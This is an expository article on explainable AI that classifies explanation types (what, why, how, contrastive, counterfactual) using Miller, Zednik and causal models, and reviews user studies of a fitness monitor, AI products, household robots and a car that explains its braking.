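# Types of explanation for AI systems and robots: what, why, how, contrastive and counterfactual

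## The questions an explanation can answer

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems and robots understandable to people. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program that let users ask why it had not done something else. Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems and returned in the 2010s, when machine learning began to produce systems that even their developers find hard to understand.

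Most researchers in the field treat an explanation as an answer to a question, and people ask many questions about a machine. An applicant turned down by a bank wants to know why, or what to do about it. The engineer who maintains the bank's scoring program wants to know which internal step went wrong, and a true and complete answer to that question may not help the applicant.

### Types of explanation

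Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, describe a scene that illustrates most types of explanation. A person asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry, where the drinks are warm, instead of the refrigerator.

A *what-explanation* describes what a system did, is doing or will do, without giving a reason. Here it would be "I am going to get a carbonated drink from the pantry." People rarely need this from each other because they have similar bodies and share much of their background. A robot and its owner have neither in common, so the owner may misread even a simple movement.

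A *why-explanation* gives the reasons or causes behind an action or output, which an onlooker usually cannot see. A *how-explanation* describes the internal steps the system took to produce its behaviour. For the robot, it would trace the process from the spoken request, through its map of the house and its planning program, to the motors.

Two further types of explanation serve people who want to act. A *how-to explanation* tells the user what to do to get a wanted result. For example, the robot will fetch a particular bottle if the user leaves it in the refrigerator overnight. A *what-if explanation* states what the system would do under conditions the user names, such as the house running out of ice. Both answer questions from a list of five that researchers tried out on a fitness monitor.

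The remaining two involve an alternative. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this instead of that?" by citing only the difference between the two. For example, the robot went to the pantry instead of the refrigerator because the pantry has drinks and the refrigerator has none. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input or situation that would have made the system behave differently. For example, if the refrigerator had contained a bottle, the robot would have gone there.

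An explanation of any type can misrepresent the system. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what actually produced the behaviour. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and psychology, distinguishes explanation from *justification*, which argues that a decision was good without necessarily reporting how the system reached it. Miller also points out that a designer who wants users to trust a system could prefer a convincing explanation to the one most likely to be true, while the user wants to understand the decision.

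Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes two senses of "why": "how come?", which asks for the process that led to something, and "what for?", which asks for its purpose. Planets are round because of physics and their roundness serves nobody's purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them round. The robot's trip to the pantry can be explained in both senses. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?", and "So that you can have a cold carbonated drink when heading out later on" answers "what for?" Sakai and Nagai think the second kind of answer matters most for robots. It is also harder for a machine to give, because the system must either contain something that works as a goal or report its builders' goal.

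### Two classifications

Miller sorts what-, how- and why-questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. He uses the *ladder of causation*, in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie rank three kinds of causal reasoning.

The lowest rung is *association*, which means inferring something unobserved from what one has observed. An onlooker who sees the robot turn towards the pantry can guess that the drinks are there. The middle rung is *intervention*, which means changing something and working out what follows, such as whether the drink still arrives if someone locks the pantry. The top rung is *counterfactual* reasoning, which starts from what actually happened, changes one part of it and works out how events would then have gone. For example, the brother drank the cold bottle this morning, and one can ask whether the robot would still have gone to the pantry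 if he had left it.

Miller places what-questions at the lowest level, how-questions in the middle and why-questions at the top. Each level depends on the ones below it, so why-questions are the hardest to answer. A how-question asks for the causes whose removal would prevent the event, and Miller counts what-if questions as how-questions. How- and why-questions are similar because answering either involves changing something and checking whether the event still happens, but the counterfactual reasoning needed for a why-question must also be consistent with what is already known about the particular case.

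*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) begins from cognitive science. The vision researcher David Marr argued in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system covers three levels. The *computational* level concerns what the system does and why that suits its surroundings. The *algorithmic* level concerns the procedure it follows, and the *implementational* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

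Zednik applies these questions to a program that estimates the risk of a loan from an applicant's income, date of birth and address. *What* the program does is map inputs to outputs, such as one applicant's details to a risk value of 0.794. The answer to *why* it does so is a regularity in the world that the mapping tracks, such as a link between low income and missed payments. The answer to *how* is the series of intermediate states between input and output, and the answer to *where* is the hardware.

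He then matches the questions to people, using a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues. Operators, such as bank tellers, enter data and read the results. Executors, in the back office, make decisions based on those results. Decision-subjects are the applicants, and data-subjects are the earlier customers whose records trained the program. Examiners audit the program, and creators build and maintain it.

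| Question | Miller: reasoning required | Zednik: level and answer | Zednik: who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative | Computational: the function from inputs to outputs | Operators |
| Why? | Counterfactual | Computational: the regularity in the world that the function tracks | Executors, examiners, data-subjects, decision-subjects |
| How? | Interventionist | Algorithmic: the intermediate states and steps | Creators |
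| Where? | – | Implementational: the physical components | Creators |

Zednik matches questions to stakeholders more loosely than the table suggests. In his conclusion he also assigns how-questions to examiners, and he allows that a data-subject may want to know in which country a company stores the data.

The larger disagreement is over "why". Miller thinks answering it takes the most sophisticated reasoning about causes. Zednik puts it on the same level as "what" and thinks answering it means looking at the environment instead of inside the machine. He illustrates this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting by weather. An answer to "why" would have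 revealed this problem, while a description of what the network did would not. A commander or a war-crimes investigator could understand that answer without knowing the network's internal values.

A how-explanation needs those internal values. Zednik's best example comes from Hupkes and colleagues, who trained networks to work out nested sums such as 5−((2−3)+7), reading from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before going on (2−3 = −1, then −1+7 = 6, then 5−6 = −1). Or it could keep a running total and flip signs as it went (5−2 = 3, then 3+3 = 6, then 6−7 = −1). Both methods give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the network used. After reading the "3", however, a network using the bracket method should hold −1 in memory, while one keeping a running total should hold 6. The researchers trained additional networks to read such values from the original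 networks' internal activity, and the readings fitted the running total better.

Authors also use "how" for quite different things. Besides the meanings Miller and Zednik give it, Sakai and Nagai use it for a robot's planned means, and in one driving study it means a message about what the car is currently doing.

| Source | What "how" asks for |
|---|---|
| Zednik | The internal steps between input and output |
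| Miller | The causes whose removal would prevent the event |
| Sakai and Nagai | The means the robot will use ("I will pour the carbonated drink into a cup, and add ice") |
| A driving study | What the car is doing now |

From here on, "how-explanation" has Zednik's meaning. The driving message and the answer about ice are both what-explanations, because they describe present or planned behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it.

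### Fact and foil

When people ask why something happened, they are often comparing it with something else they expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) traces the idea to several philosophers of the early 1980s, among them Alan Garfinkel, who told a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly said it was because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed rather than earning a living.

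Which causes are relevant depends on the foil. Miller gives the example of answering "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" with "Because she was hot." That answer works if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its *causal history*, the chain of causes that led up to it. That history has no natural end, but a contrast narrows down which part of it to cite. Lewis said that we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing something in P's history that would not have been part of Q's history, had Q happened. In his own example, he went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him.

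Lipton's *difference condition* is stricter. The explainer must cite both a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the actual history of not-Q. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still explain the trip under Lewis's rule, since it would have played no part in a journey to Oxford. It would not explain the trip under Lipton's rule, because the actual history would now contain a matching invitation from Oxford, and the reason for the choice would have to lie elsewhere. Lipton's verdict is more plausible, and Miller adopts his version.

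The difference condition also saves work, because an explainer who knows one relevant difference can give a good answer without knowing every cause of the fact.

### A spider, a beetle and a bee

Miller illustrates all this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods by their features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
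| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

What an explanation needs to include depends on the question, even when the image and the program stay the same. The program labels image J a spider. Answering a plain "why?" takes the whole first row. Answering "Why a spider and not a beetle?" takes only the columns in which the two rows differ: legs, eyes (both their number and their kind) and wings. The answer leaves out the missing stinger because beetles have none either. If the foil is a bee, the answer also mentions the missing stinger, because a bee would have one.

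People usually want less than the full list of differences. In Miller's imagined dialogue, the program answers the beetle question by citing only the number of legs, eight rather than six. When the person asks why it found eight legs, it highlights them on the picture. The person also asks why it did not choose an octopus, which has eight legs too. The program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods, which answers the question "what for?"

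A counterfactual explanation for the same picture would be "Had the image shown six legs, two compound eyes and two wings, the program would have labelled it a beetle." Shortening the condition to "had it shown six legs", to match the short contrastive answer, would make the explanation false. Changing only the legs gives a six-legged animal with eight simple eyes and no wings, which is not in the table, and Miller specifies in the 2021 paper that any combination missing from the table gives the output "Unknown".

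A contrastive answer names one or more differences that bear on the choice between fact and foil, and it can be good while leaving others out. A counterfactual explanation describes how to get a different result, so it must list every change that result requires. A single difference may therefore satisfy someone who wants to understand a decision, but not someone who wants to reverse it. A counterfactual explanation also does not need a particular foil. If the question is only what would have stopped the program from outputting "spider", removing one leg is enough.

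A foil also differs from a counterfactual in Miller's terminology. A counterfactual is the imagined absence of a *cause*, such as "no eighth leg", and a foil is an imagined alternative *outcome*, such as "beetle".

Researchers use the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes them much as above, with contrastive explanations describing why one event occurred and not another, and counterfactual ones describing the smallest input change that would give the other output. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) observes that people often conflate the two. Other papers treat one as a type of the other. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) makes counterfactuals one kind of contrastive explanation, alongside "semi-factuals", which are changes that leave the outcome as it was. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier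 systems* (2021) makes contrastive explanations a special kind of counterfactual in which the cited facts must also be necessary. Miller complains that most published methods for "why not?" questions are counterfactual and make no explicit use of the difference between fact and foil. Users must then find that difference themselves.

### Contrast in a structural causal model

A *structural causal model* makes these ideas exact. It is a set of variables with equations that state how each depends on others. *Exogenous* variables take their values from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables take theirs from the equations. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, use a standard small example with three endogenous variables: L (lightning strikes), M (someone drops a match) and F (the forest burns). Outside circumstances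 settle L and M, and the third equation is

F = L or M.

*Intervening* on a variable means deleting its equation and setting its value by hand. If lightning struck (L) and nobody dropped a match (M), setting L to "no" prevents the forest fire, so the lightning caused it. If both happened, the forest still burns when either L or M alone is set to "no". Only setting both to "no" prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair.

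Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual cause*, in Halpern's later version, is based on this reasoning. The facts X = x are an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold. First, the facts and the event both occurred. Second, giving X other values, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the event. Third, no smaller subset of these facts meets the first two conditions. Any part of an actual cause is a *partial cause*.

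Miller builds Lipton's condition on top of this. For the question "Why P rather than Q?" about a single case, the answer is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, in which the first half belongs to the fact and the second to the foil. The pair is a *contrastive cause* if:

1. X = x is a partial cause of P in the actual case;
2. Q did not happen;
3. in some hypothetical setting of the model, X = y is a partial cause of Q;
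4. the two halves have no value in common;
5. X is as large as the first four conditions allow.

The third condition requires the foil to be possible in the model. "Why not an octopus?" therefore has no contrastive answer, and the right reply is that the program cannot output "octopus". The fourth condition is the difference condition.

If the program labels a picture a bee and someone asks why it did not say "fly", two pairs meet the conditions: ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Six legs are a cause of the output "bee", since any other number would have given "Unknown", but a fly also has six legs, so the fourth condition excludes them. Miller proves a general link between contrastive and counterfactual answers. If one collects all the contrastive causes that are consistent with each other and sets the model to the second value in each pair, the output changes from the fact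 to the foil. In this example, removing the stinger and two of the wings changes the output from "bee" to "fly". A complete contrastive answer therefore contains a counterfactual, but an abbreviated one, like the answer that cites only the spider's legs, may not.

Whether a cause counts as an explanation depends on what the listener knows. Following Halpern and Pearl, Miller represents this knowledge as the set of situations the listener still considers possible. A *contrastive explanation* is a pair that meets four conditions. First, the listener accepts that P happened and Q did not. Second, the pair is a contrastive cause, though not necessarily a minimal one, in every situation the listener considers possible in which X = x holds. Third, no smaller pair would work. Fourth, the listener was unsure of the cited facts beforehand. For example, if a program outputs "Unknown" for a spider that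 has lost a leg, a user who knows about its eyes and knows it has no stinger might ask why the output was not "spider". The explanation is ⟨7 legs, 8 legs⟩.

Under the last of the four conditions, there is nothing left to explain to a user who knows the whole table and sees the output "bee", because they can already work out the stinger and the wings. In *Contrastive Explanation*, the preprint of the same paper, Miller (2018) accepts for a similar case that someone who can infer the causes needs no explanation. Most real users see the output but don't know the rules. For them, the preprint extends the definition so that an explanation can also convey part of the model, such as the rule that defines a spider.

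A contrastive question can also compare two events that both happened, such as why the program called one picture a bee and another a fly. Miller calls such questions *bi-factual* and the second event a *surrogate*, because it stands in for an imagined foil. The definition is simpler here because the second case replaces the hypothetical setting with a real one. X = x must be a partial cause of P in the first case and X = y a partial cause of Q in the second, again with no value in common and with X as large as possible. For the bee and the fly, the answer is still the stinger and wings. If developers changed the program between the two runs, the explanation can cite the changed equation. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on such questions in 2021, although a study of intensive-care doctors had found some who wanted to compare past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses.

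McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's formal definition inherits a weakness from an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which Halpern has since replaced. In the forest example, a listener who has ruled nothing out should be able to accept either lightning or the match as an explanation of the fire. The early definition allows neither, because it requires the fire to occur in every situation the listener still considers possible, and one of those has no lightning, no match and no fire. In a second example, lightning alone can start a fire, but the match does so only if someone has also spilled benzine. When the listener knows that lightning struck, the early definition produces explanations such as "lightning and no match", which include an irrelevant fact. McAreavey and Liu find that Miller's version has such faults too and even amplifies them, and they offer two repaired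 variants that keep its contrastive structure, including the difference condition.

The model also describes the program, not nature. A spider's genes make it a spider, and they also produce its eight legs. Inside the classifier, however, the leg count causes the label, and Miller explicitly says that his arrows run from leg count to label. A contrastive explanation of this sort can be faithful to a system that has learned something false about the world.

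### Whether every why-question has a foil

Miller claims that when people ask why P happened, they are always asking why P happened rather than Q, even if they don't mention Q. The claim has spread through the field, and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) still states that explanations are always contrastive, though several philosophers deny this.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that the compound question demands more, because answering it requires a full explanation of both P and the absence of Q. Someone who knows only that the animal in the picture has four wings cannot give that, but can explain why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly". Lipton's reply shows that contrastive questions are a distinct kind, but not that all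 why-questions are contrastive.

David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports his further point that traditional theories of explanation could handle contrast even if they were. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber describe the exceptions. They distinguish three kinds of contrastive question, which compare two properties of one object, two objects, or one object at two times, from the *plain-fact* question, "Why does this object have this property?", which has no foil. People ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and a good answer follows an unbroken chain of causes. Surprise typically prompts the contrastive questions.

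A defender of the universal claim can always supply a foil by reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" But as Lipton himself recognized, answering that question amounts to giving all the causes of P, so the contrast no longer narrows down which causes to give. Allowing this foil therefore makes the universal claim true but empty. Without it, Van Bouwel and Weber's curious questioner is a counterexample.

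The experiments Miller cites support a more modest claim. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate, and found that they traced the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. This is good evidence that people use counterfactuals to judge causes, but the study did not examine the foils in people's questions. Lim and Dey found that "why not?" questions were common among users of software that adapts to its surroundings, which does not show that such questions are universal.

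The modest version is enough for the designer of an AI system. A user who asks why has often just seen something unexpected, in which case there is a foil and the best answer depends on it. But users seldom state the foil. Miller concedes that eliciting it from them may be difficult or even infeasible, and suggests that a system could guess it from what would normally have happened, or from the user's gaze and gestures.

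## A fitness monitor that answers five kinds of question

Miller's arthropod classifier is imaginary, and nobody tested whether its explanations helped people understand it. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) ran such a test in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, using a small program that decides from sensor readings whether a person is exercising. They gave different groups of people different types of explanation for its decisions, then tested how well each group understood the program.

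Context-aware software picks up information about its user and surroundings and acts on it without waiting for a command. A phone that silences itself when a meeting starts is one example. Its users often cannot tell which readings it used or what rule it applied to them. Lim and colleagues worked from five questions that such users might ask:

1. *What* did the system do?
2. *Why* did it do that?
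3. *Why* did it *not* do something else?
4. *What* would it do *if* something were different?
5. *How* can I get it *to* do a particular thing?

The "why not" question is a contrastive question that states the foil explicitly. The experiments could compare explanations for only the other four questions besides "what", because the monitor's output is the answer to "what" and every participant had to see it to learn anything about the program. There could be no comparison group without it.

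### Four answers from one decision tree

The monitor used a *decision tree*, a program that sorts cases by running a series of tests on the inputs. Each result leads to either another test or a final output. In the paper's example, the monitor outputs "not exercising" because body temperature is at most 5 and pace is at most 3, both on an arbitrary scale. To produce this why-explanation, the program follows the case down the tree and lists the conditions the case met.

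A simplified tree containing that path is enough to show how the other explanations work.

| Body temperature | Pace | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 3 or less | Not exercising |
| 5 or less | Above 3 | Exercising |
| Above 5 | Any | Exercising |

Suppose the readings are a temperature of 4 and a pace of 2, and the user asks why the output was not "exercising". The program compares the path it took with a path that ends in "exercising" and reports where they differ. For the path in the second row, it answers that the pace is not above 3.

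For a how-to question, the program starts from the output the user wants, finds a path that leads to it, and reports the conditions the user still has to meet. In this example, the user needs to raise the pace above 3. A what-if question is the simplest to answer. The program runs the user's new readings through the tree and reports the result. For a temperature of 7 and a pace of 2, it reports "exercising".

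All of these explanations come directly from the tree that makes the decision, so they are faithful to it. Much of their content also overlaps. The why-not and how-to answers above contain the same fact about pace, the first as an unmet condition and the second as an instruction. Because there are only two possible outputs, asking why the monitor chose "not exercising" is almost the same as asking why it didn't choose "exercising". Someone who asked enough what-if questions could reconstruct the whole table. So if people learn more from one type of explanation than another, the reason must be how it presents the tree's logic.

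### What people learned

Participants saw examples of the program at work, with or without explanations, and then took a test of their understanding. The first experiment had 53 participants. The second had 158 and hid the meaning of the inputs. Otherwise, participants could have guessed that a warm, fast-moving person was exercising even if the explanation hadn't helped them.

People who received why-explanations understood the program best, followed by those who received why-not explanations. Both groups did better than people who received no explanation. What-if and how-to explanations brought almost no benefit. Why-explanations also made people trust the system more.

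What-if explanations did poorly because each answer gives the output for one set of readings, and the examples had already given everyone that kind of information. These answers help most when the user picks readings just either side of a threshold, such as a pace of 3 and then a pace of 4, but a user who doesn't yet suspect there is a threshold has no reason to pick those.

The gap between why and why not is more surprising, since the two are logically so close. A likely reason is that why-not explanations leave the reader more to work out. The why-explanation in the example states a complete row of the table, which the reader can apply directly to the next case. The why-not explanation states a condition that was not met, so the reader has to reverse it and infer the rest of the rule. "Because the pace is not above 3" is true, but it doesn't mention temperature. A reader who concludes that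 pace alone determines the answer will be wrong about the case with a temperature of 7 and a pace of 2.

Miller and Lipton admire this economy in contrastive answers, but it has a drawback here. A contrastive answer omits whatever the fact and foil share, including information that people need to predict other cases. People given the more complete answer will therefore do better on a test of whether they have learned the whole rule.

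Lim and colleagues qualify both of the weaker results by noting that their participants had no expectations of their own to contrast with the program's output and no task that required getting it to act. Someone whose monitor doesn't count a brisk walk as exercise expected "exercising", so they have a real foil. They may also want the next walk to count, and a how-to explanation would tell them what to do differently. The experiments therefore show that why-explanations are the best of the four for teaching new users how a small program works, but they give little reason to drop the others from a product that people use for their own purposes.

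A why-explanation read off a decision tree gets longer with every test on the path. Twenty conditions are harder to remember than two, so a shorter contrastive answer might well work better for a larger tree.

Lim and Dey later built the Intelligibility Toolkit, software that helps developers of context-aware applications generate eight types of explanation automatically. People had turned out to want answers to several questions besides those above.

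### What people ask when they can choose

The evidence for that came from a separate 2009 study by Lim and Dey, *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*. They described situations involving such applications to people online and collected the questions they would ask. Many of the questions fitted the list of five, while others concerned the information the system had used, what else it could have done, how certain it was, and how to control it.

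A decade later, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, adapted this approach to machine learning. They worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer and compiled these into a list called the XAI Question Bank. Three of its nine main categories cover descriptive facts: what data the system learned from (*input*), what it produces (*output*) and how well it works (*performance*). Another covers *how* the whole model reaches its predictions, and three more are the familiar *why*, *why not* and *what if*.

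The last two categories are "how to be that" and "how to still be this". A counterfactual explanation answers "how to be that" by describing what would have to change for the system to give a different prediction. The answer to "how to still be this", sometimes called a semi-factual, describes how much could change without altering the prediction. For a person with a temperature of 4 and a pace of 2, the fitness monitor's prediction would change at a pace of 4 but stay the same at a pace of 3.

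Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM. They asked what users of those products wanted to know, and showed cards with the question categories to prompt discussion. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside another 22 that did not apply to AI products in general. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, what a technical term meant, and what other people had experienced with the system.

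Why and why-not questions about particular decisions came up for every product, and the interviewees often ranked them as the most important. They repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, partly because they thought an accuracy figure would mean little to ordinary users. Only three of the 170 questions were what-if or how-to-be questions.

This ranking closely resembles the results of the fitness monitor study, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. To save time, the researchers had put why and why not on one card, and what if and both how-to-be questions on another, so the ranking cannot separate why from why not. Few commercial products then answered what-if questions, and Liao and colleagues warn that people's demands may change once they know such answers are possible. Several interviewees saw uses for what-if answers as soon as they considered the idea. One thought supply-chain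 managers could adjust the system's recommendation and see the effect on cost.

The interviews also show that some users ask a why-question to find out how to get a different result. A designer of another supply-chain tool explained that its users need the reason for a predicted delay because it determines what they do next. If the cause is the weather, they can do nothing, but if it is something small, a quick telephone call may help.

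An answer to "why?" can also raise a what-if question. One interviewee, who worked on a tool that predicts clothing sales, had tried LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by showing how much each feature contributed to it. LIME could indicate that a pair of trousers would not sell because of its boot cut. The interviewee immediately wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, but could not find that out from a fixed list of contributing features.

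All of this evidence came from designers reporting what they believed their users wanted. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes a way to ask users directly, which was used in interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. The interviewers asked which questions the AI would need to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy, then why the person would ask each question and what a good answer would look like. In one example, four of five questions were why-questions and the other was about the system's output. The follow-up about a good answer is useful because a question's wording can mislead, as the supply-chain managers' "why?" shows.

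In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) had 12 art historians think aloud while using an AI image search for their own research, for about 25 minutes each. The participants were not asked to come up with questions. Three of the study's researchers then compared the transcripts with the 49 questions in the Question Bank.

The art historians often asked questions that the bank did not include, so the researchers added 11. Some were about the interface, such as what a button does. Others were about where the recommended images came from, how many the system could recommend, and why it displayed particular images before the user had searched for anything. Participants also asked who had made the system and whether it learned from their use of it. Few of these questions require explaining the model's reasoning, but people asked them while doing real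 work, which researchers could not observe in either the fitness monitor study or the IBM interviews.

Sipos and colleagues also found the question bank hard to apply. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Counts of question types therefore depend partly on who sorts the remarks.

### Questions for household robots

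A robot works in the same physical space as its user, so more kinds of explanation are useful. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Explanation Types and Need Indicators in Human–Agent Collaborations*, reviewed research on people working with robots and other artificial agents. They distinguish *introspective* explanations, which are about the agent itself (such as why a robot stopped chopping), from *assistive* ones, which help the user with the user's own task (such as why a novice cook's onions need longer). The five questions put to the fitness monitor are all about the system, so they don't cover assistive explanations.

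The largest of these collections comes from the same group. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes or cooking shrimp, and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each scene, participants wrote two questions about the robot's behaviour and two that went beyond the scene, and rated how important it was that a robot could answer each one. The researchers sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

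| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Assessment of the task or of itself | 10.7% | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
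| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Beliefs, emotions and opinions | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
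| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

The most common category consists largely of what-questions, the one type that the 2009 experiments could not test, because everyone could see the fitness monitor's output. A robot's owner, however, may have been at work when it cleaned the kitchen, and even someone watching may not notice which ingredients it used. Questions about what the robot had done made up 36% of those about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, which had already shown much of the detail.

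Why-questions made up about a tenth of the total, although most research on explainable robots concentrates on them. Of the 190 why-questions, 54 named an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" The other 72% did not, but Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot could often infer the alternative. If someone asks why it chose the orange, the alternative is probably one of the other fruits on the table.

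There were 77 what-if questions and 54 why-questions with an explicit alternative. What-if questions belong to the category of potential problems, which also includes questions about how the robot makes sure it does things correctly. Participants rated this category the most important, with an average of 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 5 after adjustment for differences between people and scenes. Questions about how the robot knew something followed at about 3.95. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's beliefs, emotions and opinions scored lower, at 3.53.

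These results nearly reverse those of the IBM interviews, in which why-questions ranked high and what-if questions hardly appeared. Differences between the systems can explain much of this. The IBM products mostly gave predictions and recommendations to people who had to decide whether to accept them, and knowing the reasons helps with that decision. A household robot acts by itself and may drop a plate or frighten a pet when nobody is there, so its owner has good reason to ask in advance what it would do if something went wrong.

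The choice of scenes probably also reduced the number of why-questions. The videos came from public demonstrations of robots carrying out their tasks, and only a few of the written reports included a failure, such as a broken plate. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, and a robot that folds a shirt properly offers few surprises. The researchers would like to add videos of robots making errors or breaking social norms. The second pair of questions also invited people to look beyond the scene, which would favour questions about abilities and hypothetical situations.

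The importance ratings also need careful interpretation, because participants rated only the questions they had written themselves. No category averaged below 3.5, so people considered why-questions fairly important too. The highest-rated category averaged 0.43 points more than why-questions. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it is smaller than the differences between people in how high they rated questions in general.

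Experience with robots also affected what people asked. The 76 participants with little experience asked 23.3% of their questions about details of what the robot had done, compared with 15.7% for the 24 with more experience. The share of questions about the state of the surroundings was also about three times as large in the less experienced group. More experienced participants asked relatively more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. A company that tests its robot's explanations on its own engineers could therefore easily underestimate how much other users want plain facts.

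Questions about how the robot decided are the closest to requests for a how-explanation in Zednik's sense. Wachowiak and colleagues link them to Marr's algorithmic level. In their example, someone asks a robot how it chose the amount of water for the plants, and it could answer that it measured the soil moisture and compared it with a recommended target. Together with questions about technical details, such questions made up only about 8% of the total.

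A robot needs different information to answer each type of question. To say what it did, it needs a record of its actions and the objects it handled. To say whether it could do something else, it needs a list of its abilities or a model that predicts them. To judge how well a task went, it needs a standard of normal performance. Many recent robots use a language model to turn such information into conversation. If the information is missing, the language model can still produce a fluent answer, but it may be unrelated to what the robot did.

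## A car that says what it is doing and why

Unlike someone questioning a household robot, the driver of a car that brakes by itself has only a second or so to take in an explanation and no chance to ask for one, so designers have to decide in advance which type the car will give. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared describing what the car is doing with giving the reason for it.

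Sixty-four students drove a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The 12-kilometre course ran through city streets, suburbs and highway and took about half an hour. When debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, the car braked automatically. About a second before the car braked, a voice gave a message that depended on the student's group.

| Message | Type of explanation |
|---|---|
| "Car is braking" | What |
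| "Obstacle ahead" | Why |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | What and why |
| No message | None |

Koo and colleagues call "Car is braking" a "how" message, but in the terms used here it is a what-explanation.

### How drivers responded

Students who heard only the description, "Car is braking," drove worst. They ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the description and the reason. Among students who did not hear the description, hearing the reason made no difference to their driving.

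Students who heard the reason, with or without the description, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. According to Koo and colleagues, the combined message went with the safest driving but produced the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration, while the reason alone ("Obstacle ahead") produced the least. They suggest that the combined message gives drivers too much to process at once, and recommend using it in emergencies and giving the reason alone when safety is not at stake.

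They think the poor driving was mainly due to the message "Car is braking" making drivers passive. The message implied that the car was in charge, so drivers felt less responsible even for the steering, which the car never took over. They also suggest that hearing that the car was braking, but not why, left drivers uncertain about the situation.

The study measured neither passivity nor uncertainty, and each account has trouble explaining one of the groups. Students who heard the combined message drove most safely, even though they were also told that the car was braking. The passivity account works for them only if mentioning the obstacle restored their sense of responsibility. The uncertainty account explains that group well but has trouble with the students who heard nothing. They also had to guess why the car was braking, yet they drove about as well as those who heard "Obstacle ahead".

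The statistical evidence is weak too. Each group had only 16 people, all aged 18 to 27. The researchers measured collisions, speeding, missed traffic lights, missed stop signs, road-edge excursions and driving time, and the messages had a significant effect only on the excursions. If the messages did nothing and the six measures were unrelated, at least one measure would reach the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. The paper reports F(1,60) = 6.92 and p < 0.01 for the excursions, but that F value gives a p of about 0.011. A standard correction for six tests would require p below 0.0083. Still, the gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is about 1.3 standard deviations, large enough to make the experiment worth repeating with more drivers.

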